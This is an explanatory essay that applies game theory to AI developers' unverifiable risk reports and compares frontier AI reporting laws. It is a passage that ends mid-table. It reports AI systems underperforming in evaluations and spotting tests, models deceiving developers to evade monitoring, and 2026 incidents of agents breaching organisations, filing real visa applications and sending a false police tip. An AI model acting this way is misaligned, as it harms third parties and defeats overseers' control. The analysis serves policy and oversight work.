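# When AI developers report model risks that regulators cannot verify

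## Developers, regulators and the basic reporting game

AI regulation relies heavily on what companies report about their own models. A developer, meaning a company that trains a highly capable general-purpose model, tests the model, sees where it fails and knows roughly what it would cost to make it safer. A regulator, meaning a public authority that can set conditions on the model's release, learns most of this from the developer, if at all, and often cannot confirm a report by the time it has to decide. Economists call this gap in knowledge asymmetric information. Researchers can analyze its effects with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

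Much of the theory is older than the AI industry. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, Mäler gave the example of a government that wants to deregulate a firm but doesn't know the firm's costs, while its managers do. Applied to AI, the theory bears on three questions: what a report can convey when the regulator cannot verify it, who gains when the developer knows more than the regulator, both in one decision and over many, and which ways of checking reports change the outcome.

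### What a developer may know and not say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, lists information that developers have and outsiders mostly lack: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations. Leading companies also have more capable systems in-house than any available to the public. Developers keep some of this secret for ordinary commercial and security reasons, so their secrecy is not by itself evidence that a model is dangerous.

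*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller list of what developers could usefully tell governments. It includes current and planned training runs, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), incidents and near misses, signs of dangerous abilities such as deception or help with weapons, and the safeguards in place. It also includes cases where a company's own safety procedures failed or the company never adopted them. Companies have little reason to volunteer this last item, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if it is missing.

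Regulators have even more difficulty observing models that developers use internally. Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer cooperates. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only by the company's staff gets none of this outside scrutiny. It may also run with fewer restrictions than the public version and have access to the company's own code. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing starts. An AI regulator needs information to know what to ask for, but can get that information only by asking. Reporting laws only partly solve this problem, because the California and New York statutes that Kwon and Casper read in January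 2026 require summaries of risk but not the underlying test data.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a template for such reports. It cites the case of Mythos Preview, a model that the developer Anthropic hosted internally, and cautions that a report is only as useful as the regulator's capacity to assess it. This problem is separate from the inability to verify, because an agency with too few specialists could receive a complete and truthful report and still make the wrong decision. In the game below, the regulator has all the expertise it needs but cannot check what the developer reports.

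The last item is the cost of safeguards, which matters because a developer that calls a safety measure ruinously expensive may be exaggerating or may be right. Regulators of older industries have the same problem. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2014) on the economist Jean Tirole says that authorities' lack of information about firms' costs and the quality of what they supply often gives the firms a natural advantage. Fryer argues in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that the regulator often cannot observe an AI developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that the developer knows this and behaves strategically.

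### Hidden knowledge, hidden action and plain ignorance

Fryer's list combines two problems that economists treat separately. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) called them hidden action and hidden information, or hidden knowledge. In both cases one party, the agent, makes choices that affect another, the principal. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does. Arrow's examples are a patient who cannot judge how diligently a physician is working and a society that cannot fully monitor a polluter. With hidden knowledge, the principal may see the action but not the facts needed to judge whether it was the right one. Arrow's example is a factory in a planned economy that knows how much it could produce but does not disclose it, because a lower target is easier to meet.

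A developer can present both problems at once, because how carefully it tests a model is a hidden action and what it learns from the tests is hidden knowledge. A regulator may see that the model was released with a certain filter but not know whether the test results justified a stronger one.

Regulators can rarely tell from outcomes alone how dangerous a model is and how much its developer has done to control the danger. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies a regulated firm whose cost equals an intrinsic cost, known only to its manager, minus whatever the manager saves through effort. The regulator sees only the final cost. If that is 7, the intrinsic cost may have been 8 and the manager saved 1, or it may have been 10 and the manager saved 3. Similarly, a year without incidents may mean that a model is harmless, or that it is dangerous and its developer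 has watched it closely.

From here on, private information means hidden knowledge, which is what the developer knows and the regulator does not about the model's risk or the cost of reducing it. Hidden action also recurs, because a developer that must report what it finds can decide not to look.

There are also risks that nobody understands. Bengio and colleagues treat gaps in scientific understanding separately from information asymmetries, and stress that closing the gaps would not remove the asymmetries. Developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model. Some models can tell a test from real use, and researchers have seen models underperform in evaluations. A developer may therefore report in good faith that its model is safe, and be wrong. Penalties for lying and rewards for candour cannot reveal the missing fact, because no one has it. A reporting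 rule can still show which tests the developer ran, what it found, and how unsure its staff are.

### The release example

A small numerical game makes the rest precise. A developer has finished a model, which is either high-risk or low-risk. The developer knows which. The regulator does not, and must choose between free release and release with safeguards, such as refusal training, content filters and limits on use. The regulator wants whatever is best for the public. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are these:

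| Decision | Developer, either kind of model | Public, low-risk model | Public, high-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| Release with safeguards | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the developer knows whether its model is high-risk or low-risk, and this risk level is the developer's *type*. The idea comes from Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). Such games had seemed to lead to an endless regress, because the regulator's choice depends on what it thinks the developer knows, the developer's report depends on what it thinks the regulator believes, and so on. Harsanyi avoided the regress by assuming that a lottery settles the unknown facts before play begins. Each player sees only part of the result, but everyone knows the probabilities. In the release example, the probability of a high-risk model is 0.3. That figure is the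 regulator's *prior*, the probability it assigns to high risk before it has heard or seen anything.

Two labels are a simplification. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) model AI regulation as a game of this kind and define a provider's type as the entire distribution of evidence that its model would generate under testing. They note that a provider may misreport its type if the regulator simply asks.

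The shared prior is easier to dispute, because nobody has a long accident record for new AI models, and a developer and a regulator could sincerely disagree about how often such models turn out dangerous. Harsanyi extended his theory to players whose beliefs do not come from a shared prior, but Laffont and Tirole, like most later authors, assume that both sides have one. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and much of what follows depends less on its exact value than on whether it is above or below a certain threshold.

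To find that threshold, write q for the regulator's probability that the model is high-risk. Free release then gives the public, on average,

10 × (1 − q) − 20 × q = 10 − 30q.

Safeguards give the public a certain payoff of 4, while free release gives an expected payoff of 10 − 30q. The regulator therefore permits free release when q ≤ 0.2, since by convention it permits when indifferent, at exactly 0.2. At the prior of 0.3, free release is worth only 1, so a regulator that learns nothing more imposes safeguards on every model, including the seven in ten that do not need them. If the prior were 0.1, free release would be worth 7 and the regulator would permit it for every model.

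The −20 can be an average over uncertain outcomes. If a high-risk model on free release causes a serious accident one time in four, leaving the public at −110, and otherwise yields the usual 10, the average is 0.25 × (−110) + 0.75 × 10 = −20. This is consistent with the ignorance described above, since the developer knows that its test results are bad but not whether the accident will happen.

The developer's column is more questionable, because it gives free release a payoff of 10 whatever the type. Bengio and colleagues give some support for this, noting that many harms from AI fall on third parties and that legal liability for them remains unclear. But a developer would presumably suffer something from a catastrophe it caused. If it expected to lose 24 whenever the one-in-four accident happened, free release of a high-risk model would give it 10 − 0.25 × 24 = 4, the same as release with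 safeguards. The accident lowers the public's payoff by 120, from 10 to −110, so a developer that expected to bear more than a fifth of the damage would want safeguards on its own dangerous models. Most of the conflict would then disappear, so the example describes developers that expect to bear less than a fifth.

A developer's report is a *message*, which in this game is either "high-risk" or "low-risk". The regulator's *posterior* is the probability, calculated by Bayes' rule, that it assigns to a model being high-risk after receiving a message or any other news. Suppose outside researchers have a test that every low-risk model and half of the high-risk models pass. Out of 100 models, all 70 low-risk ones and 15 of the 30 high-risk ones pass. The posterior for a model that passes is therefore 15/85, or about 0.18. This is below 0.2, so the regulator permits free release, which gives the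 public an expected payoff of about 4.7. Only high-risk models fail, so the posterior for a model that fails is 1.

This calculation was easy because the test, unlike a developer, has no interests of its own. When a developer reports, the regulator has to ask what each type of developer would choose to say. An *equilibrium* specifies both sides' strategies together. Mäler describes it as an outcome in which no player can do better by switching strategy, given correct expectations about the others. When the developer has private information, the regulator's beliefs must also follow from the developer's strategy by Bayes' rule. Honest reporting to a regulator that believes every report is not an equilibrium, because a developer with a high-risk model could report "low-risk" and receive 10 instead of 4, leaving the public with −20.

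*Commitment* is the power to bind oneself to a rule that one will later want to break. Suppose the regulator encourages candour by promising free release to any developer that admits to a high-risk model. After the admission, the regulator's posterior probability that the model is high-risk is 1. Keeping the promise would leave the public 20 worse off, while breaking it would leave the public 4 better off. A regulator that is free to choose will therefore break it, and a developer that expects this has no reason to confess. Mäler calls such promises empty. According to Laffont and Tirole, regulators in particular make them because the current administration cannot bind future ones.

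If the regulator could simply see the type, it would permit free release of the low-risk models and require safeguards on the rest. Each side would then average

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.

With full information each side gets 8.2, which is the benchmark for any scheme of reporting or checking. With no communication each side gets 4. The difference of 4.2 is the *surplus*, which is what each side could gain over no communication. All of it comes from not imposing unnecessary safeguards on low-risk models (0.7 × 6 = 4.2). So when the regulator has no grounds for believing a developer whose model is low-risk, both the developer and the public lose.

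### Risk that persists and risk drawn afresh

Developers release one model after another, and what the regulator learned about the last one may or may not help it assess the next. At one extreme, nature draws the developer's type once, so the developer is permanently high-risk or low-risk, perhaps because of how it trains all its models. At the other extreme, nature draws a new type for every model.

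Suppose a regulator learns for certain that a developer's current model is low-risk. If the developer's type persists, q stays at 0 and the regulator can permit free release from then on. If each model's type is drawn independently, q returns to 0.3 for the next model and the regulator requires safeguards again. Most real cases probably fall between these two. Suppose a low-risk developer turns high-risk before its next model with probability 0.15, and a high-risk one turns low-risk with probability 0.35, which keeps the long-run share of high-risk models at 0.3. Then q rises from 0 to 0.15 for the second model and 0.225 for the third. The regulator permits free release twice and then, if it has learned nothing new, goes back to requiring safeguards.

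Results about repeated games can change completely depending on whether the hidden state changes over time. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) compares the two cases for two players with directly opposed interests. When the state never changes, a case Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler first analysed in work on arms control, the informed player has an optimal strategy that reveals information at the first stage, if at all, and makes no use of it afterwards. When the state changes, the uninformed player's belief drifts back towards the long-run odds, as q did above, and the informed player typically has to reveal information repeatedly. These results do not carry over unaltered to the release example, where the players' interests are not directly opposed because both want free release for a low-risk model.

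The same split appears in the theory of regulatory contracts. Laffont and Tirole summarise earlier work on regulators that can commit to a long-term scheme. If the firm's type is drawn afresh each period, all the inefficiency falls in the first period, because the firm knows no more than the regulator about its later types when it signs the contract. If the type is fixed, the regulator can do no better than repeat the one-period scheme, so the inefficiency recurs every period.

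Which description fits AI depends on the secret in question. A developer's competence and the cost of its safeguards probably carry over from one model to the next. A particular model's dangers carry over less reliably, because developers can't predict the results of a new training run well. Internal systems fit neither description neatly because, as Kwon and Casper observe, companies can keep retraining and reconnecting them with no release date to separate one round from the next.

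## What regulators can check today, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

The regulator in the release example cannot check what the developer reports. Real regulators face the same difficulty for several reasons, and a law that removes one may leave the others in place. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require reports about the most capable models, known as frontier models. A series of incidents in 2026 gave the first evidence of which problems such laws help regulators detect.

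### Four obstacles to verification

A regulator can verify a report if it can establish whether the report is true before it has to decide. To do this, it must know that the system or event exists (awareness), have a legal right to the evidence (access), have staff with the skill and time to examine that evidence (capacity), and have a conclusive test.

A regulator must get past all four obstacles to verify a report. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, independently of the others, it could verify only about 41% of the reports it received (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Perfect legal access would raise that to about 51%.

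Regulators' lack of awareness is worst for internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper define as making a system available for use only inside the company that built it. They describe a circular problem in which a regulator has to ask for information before it can know what to ask for. A regulator faces the same problem even in determining whether the law applies, since that can depend on how much computing power went into training or how staff use the model.

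Their clearest example is a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds). But the department would have to know which company to ask. The bill bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but it counts a model as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and the department would probably find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the model.

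The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, and to renew the statement every two years. The statement names the company, its main owners and people the state can contact. New York will therefore know which companies to ask, but it won't learn from the statement which internal models they run.

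The laws also leave developers to decide when internal use requires a review. California and New York both require one before a company uses a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". The laws also don't define how much a model must change before the company has to disclose the change. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. The model may be very different by March, but if the company judged each change minor, it would not have had to disclose anything between its regular reports.

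Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define internal deployment to include any model that a company uses for privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Unlike Kwon and Casper's, their definition covers a model on public sale that also helps to build its successor. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how long such models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tested the model's ability to fool its monitors. They find that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose. They concede that some of the information they want reported would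 be useful to competitors, and suggest giving the public summaries and regulators the details.

Lack of access is clearest in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but gives it no power to inspect a company's premises, models or test data. Charnock and colleagues give an example of what access can add. David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. SB 53 does not allow the state to require a similar exercise.

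Regulators may also lack the time to check what developers report. SB 53 lets a developer publish its summary of a new model's risks on the day it releases the model, so even an agency with many specialists might have no chance to check the summary first. The form of the reports adds to the work. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Staff who receive reports from several companies may find that no two measure the same thing. New York's RAISE Act at least covers the cost of oversight by making large developers pay the expenses of the office responsible for it.

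Even a regulator with full legal powers and plenty of staff can't verify a risk when the tests for it are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues found that some models can tell a test from real use, which can make the results inconclusive. Charnock and colleagues add that the elaborate benchmarks for AI research ability are hard to run reliably, and that the best models may be nearing the top scores, where a benchmark can no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. Legislation that requires developers to hand over their results can't solve this problem, because the developers can't draw firm conclusions from inconclusive results either.

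### The reporting laws compared

Of the three state laws, only California's applied during 2026. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats announced that the state's governor had signed Senate Bill 315, and the technology vendor Carahsoft dates the signing to 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

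The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A code of practice published that July sets out in more detail what companies that sign it must do.

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place most duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | What the authority may inspect | Maximum penalty |
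|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public safety framework and release reports; critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months | No inspection power in the act | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries every three months | Summaries only, without the underlying test data | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
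| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus registration and a yearly independent audit | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Incidents within 72 hours; redacted audit report within 30 days of receipt | Redacted audit report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Safety framework; detailed reports on models placed on the market; serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Documents on request; the model itself, through an evaluation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

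In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable public safety or law enforcement authority within 24 hours. The EU's inspection powers and fines come from the AI Act as adopted in 2024, and its deadlines come from the 2025 code.

The EU has by far the strongest powers on paper, but it normally sees less of models that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper note that a company must submit the detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of what a model can do, when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the Commission mainly receives the safety framework, which describes the company's procedures in general terms. There is a legal argument that building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, but Kwon and Casper describe the boundaries of the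 Act's scope as untested.

The quarterly summaries are the states' main source of information on internal models, but they have weaknesses. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. It must still follow its own published framework, which has to explain how it assesses such risks. California also lets a developer replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change.

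Only Illinois requires an outside auditor to examine the evidence. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final text, gives the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The state gets less. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer sends the agency and the attorney general the same redacted copy of the audit report that it publishes. The audit partly makes up for the state's lack of access and capacity, provided that the state can trust an auditor the developer hires.

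### Which events count, and what silence costs

Reporting deadlines attract the most attention. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's legislators won back a 72-hour limit after the governor proposed California's 15 days. They also changed when the clock starts. California's starts when the developer discovers an incident, while New York's also starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This makes it harder to delay a report by keeping an internal inquiry open.

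But the deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, which the states define narrowly and in almost identical words. SB 53 lists four kinds. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk coming true, which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth, which requires no physical harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

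Only this fourth kind warns a state before people are hurt, and it depends heavily on the developer's judgement. The developer has to notice the deception, decide that its test was not designed to provoke it, and decide that the increase in risk is material. If it decides any of these points in its own favour, it files no report, so the state has nothing to question.

A developer that knowingly lies takes some risk, because the state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But to win a case, the attorney general would need to show that the company's statement did not match what it knew, which requires internal evidence that the state does not receive. The fines are also small relative to the companies they apply to, which all have annual revenue above $500 million. California's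 cap of $1 million per violation is therefore always less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. The penalty needed to deter lying depends on the chance of detection, which later calculations cover. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York mention only large developers.

Opinions differ on whether SB 53 provides for verification at all. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group calling for a stricter national law, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable. It traces the law's approach to *The California Report on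 Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to check the companies' claims.

The text of the act supports the advocacy group on this point. It requires disclosure, protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general sue, but it provides no routine check on whether a disclosure is true. A lawsuit could bring out internal documents, but the attorney general would first need grounds to sue. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves call the law a first step and write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports, so this is the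 view of people close to the law and the industry.

The public can check even less than the state can. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a public records request. Cal OES may pass them to legislators and the governor, and may remove trade secrets first. It will publish anonymised totals from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. However, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites the public as well as developers to report incidents, so the state does not depend entirely on the companies for reports.

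### The federal process of October 2026

The federal government began to build its own reporting process in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for companies to disclose them. The next day, three federal agencies, responsible for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

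Its definition of an incident is much wider than the states'. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator has set. The event counts even if nobody is hurt and nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an outsider manipulated the agent into it. The guidance also covers near misses, which stop short of an incident but create a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

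The agencies want developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, reconstruct what the agent did and strengthen controls before the system runs again. This also affects access, because an investigator who arrives months later can only examine records that somebody kept.

Federal guidance could gain legal force through state law. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident rules if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the substitute breaks California law if it does not meet the federal standard. The substitute does not have to include reporting to California. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the reports.

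### What happened in 2026

In the best-known incident of the year, AI agents belonging to OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI gives its own account of the attack in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

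*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, uses the case to test the reporting laws. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation of such an incident or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the industry. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited in scope, and GovAI finds that they produced useful lessons but left important questions open.

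On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In October, as Hoefer describes, the company disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website instead of filling in a practice form. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Another Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

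| Event | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When the developer knew | When an authority was told | Did the law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents | 20 July | OpenAI notified EU authorities | Not in California, according to state officials; the EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
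| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic | By 30 July | No later than the public disclosure of 30 July | Probably not in California |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | By October | Anthropic told the federal government; public in October | Probably not in California |
| Anthropic model sends false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic | Late September | Early October | Probably not in California |

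"Probably not" is an inference from the text of SB 53. GovAI and Hoefer report no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses from these events, so only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply. The company is the first to judge whether any of the models did that, and whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would have made little difference had they been in force. They apply to nearly the same list of incidents, so an event below California's threshold would probably be below theirs too. The federal definition fits these events better. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and the other three events seem to fit the definition as well. But so far the definition appears only in voluntary guidance.

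Philadelphia's police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the false tip. Almost all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed what its model had done. The company then told the police within days, or at most a couple of weeks. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have started running only in late September, when the company learned the facts. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does not speed up discovery, and it may give developers a slight incentive not to look very hard.

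These cases also suggest that developers do not always know more than others. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were behind it. The Philadelphia police had the false tip for two months but had no way of knowing that an AI model had written it, and Anthropic, whose model it was, did not know about the tip. In both cases, part of the missing information was which company's model was linked to the event. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to its source.

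GovAI also recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that the serious ones be independently investigated. It wants laws to specify which data developers must preserve, and to require developers to plan repairs that someone then checks. It also proposes a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, which belongs with the discussion of leniency. Most of these proposals would help with awareness and access. They would do less about inconclusive tests, although a well-investigated incident can show what a model does in conditions that no test reproduced.

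### Incidents missing from the record

A list of known incidents leaves out those that went unnoticed or were kept quiet. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent ones through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Developers could also have filed reports that the public has not heard of, because California keeps its reports confidential and has yet to publish its first annual totals. The way these incidents became public is therefore weaker evidence that mandatory reporting failed than it seems.

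The number of entries for each company also does not show which company is more dangerous. Anthropic accounts for three of the four events in the table, and it disclosed all three. A developer that searched its logs less thoroughly, or published less of what it found, would have a shorter list. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what failed, what engineers knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove.

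The release example shows how much the missing incidents can matter. Suppose that a high-risk model causes an incident during testing with probability 0.5 and a low-risk model with probability 0.1. The prior probability of high risk is 0.3, as before. If every incident came to light, the probability that a model with a clean record is high-risk would be

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.78, or about 0.19.

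This is just below the threshold of 0.2, so the regulator would permit free release. Now suppose that only half of all incidents come to light, whichever kind of model causes them. A high-risk model then keeps a clean record with probability 0.75 and a low-risk one with probability 0.95, and the calculation becomes

(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.225 / 0.89, or about 0.25.

The record is the same, but the regulator should now require safeguards. With these numbers, a clean record justifies free release only if at least 94% of incidents come to light. The regulator cannot learn the true share from the record, and Anthropic took two months to notice the Philadelphia tip, which suggests that developers don't know the share either.

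## What a regulator can learn from a report that costs nothing to falsify

A clean incident record may only mean that nobody noticed the incidents, so a regulator often has little evidence beyond what the developer tells it. The simplest case to analyse is one where the developer loses nothing by filing a false report, because nobody can disprove it in time, no fine follows, and the staff who write it have no qualms. Economists call such a message *cheap talk*, because it affects payoffs only through what the listener does after hearing it. State laws forbid some false statements, so real reports are not pure cheap talk, but they come close when a developer that lies is unlikely to get caught.

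### When every developer wants free release

In the release example, both types of developer want free release, so all of them would report "low-risk" to a regulator that acted on their reports. The regulator's posterior would stay at 0.3, so it would do better to impose safeguards.

More elaborate reports don't help. Both types of developer choose whichever message gives the best chance of free release, so in equilibrium every message they use must give the same chance. The posteriors average out to the prior, so at least one message leaves the regulator's posterior at 0.3 or higher, where it always imposes safeguards. Since that message gives no chance of free release, none of the others can either, and the regulator imposes safeguards after every message. Each side gets 4, and the surplus of 4.2 is lost. *Lecture 4* from an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general result that a sender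 who always wants the same one of two decisions cannot convey anything useful by cheap talk.

With a prior of 0.1, the report is still uninformative, but the regulator permits free release of every model, which gives the developer 10 and the public 7. If the regulator knew each model's type, both would get 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

| Payoff | Prior 0.3, cheap talk | Prior 0.3, full knowledge | Prior 0.1, cheap talk | Prior 0.1, full knowledge |
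|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a low-risk model | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer of a high-risk model | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Developers on average | 4 | 8.2 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Public on average | 4 | 8.2 | 7 | 9.4 |

So developers gain from unverifiable reports only if the regulator starts out trusting and their models are high-risk. If the regulator starts out suspicious, the developer of a low-risk model loses 6 and the developer of a high-risk model gains nothing. A company that is confident in its models therefore has a reason to want its reports checked, at least while the regulator is suspicious. It also has a large stake in the regulator's prior, because moving it from 0.21 to 0.19 through lobbying or good publicity would raise the developer's payoff from 4 to 10 without anyone learning anything about the model.

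There is an exception when a developer reports on two models at once. Wolitzky explains the idea, which comes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, with a seller who has two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller always wants a sale but has no reason to lie about which good is better. Similarly, suppose a developer has two models, each with an independent 0.3 probability of being high-risk. It reports only which one is safer, tossing a coin if they are equally risky. The model it names is high-risk only if both are, which has probability 0.09, so the regulator permits free release. The other is high-risk with probability 0.51, so the regulator requires safeguards. The developer's average payoff per model rises from 4 to 7, and the public's rises from 4 to 5.65.

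The developer gets one free release whichever model it names, so it has no reason to lie if it cares equally about both models. But if the riskier one is more profitable, as a more capable model might be, the developer will name that one and the regulator will learn nothing about risk. Wolitzky raises the same doubt about such equilibria in general, because even a slight preference could determine what the sender says.

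### Partly aligned interests

A developer that expects to bear more than a fifth of the damage from its accidents wants safeguards on its own high-risk models. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium even without checks, because developers of high-risk and low-risk models each prefer the treatment meant for them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when the interests of the two sides, here the developer and the regulator, align only partly.

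Their model replaces the two types and two decisions with continuous scales. In the AI case, an AI model's risk can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The regulator chooses how strict to be, also from 0 to 1. It wants strictness to equal risk, and its loss is the square of the difference. The developer also wants stricter rules for riskier models, but its ideal strictness is always 0.05 below the regulator's, and its loss is the squared distance from that lower target. The 0.05 is the developer's *bias*, and the regulator knows it.

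The regulator cannot rely on developers to report their exact risk. If it took every number at face value, a developer with a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55 and get the strictness it wanted. If the regulator foresaw this and added 0.05 to every report, the developer would understate by 0.10, and so on.

Vague reports can be credible because a developer that misreports has to accept a large jump in strictness. Suppose the developer reports only which of several ranges its risk falls in, and the regulator sets strictness at the midpoint of that range. A developer whose risk lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting either one, since otherwise developers just to one side of the boundary would misreport. Its preferred strictness, 0.05 below the boundary, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, so the lower midpoint is 0.10 further from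 the boundary than the upper one. Each midpoint is half a range from the boundary, so the lower range must be 0.20 longer than the upper range, which is four times the bias.

With three ranges, the lengths are x, x − 0.2 and x − 0.4. They must add up to 1, so x is about 0.53.

| Report | Risks it covers | Strictness that follows |
|---|---|---|
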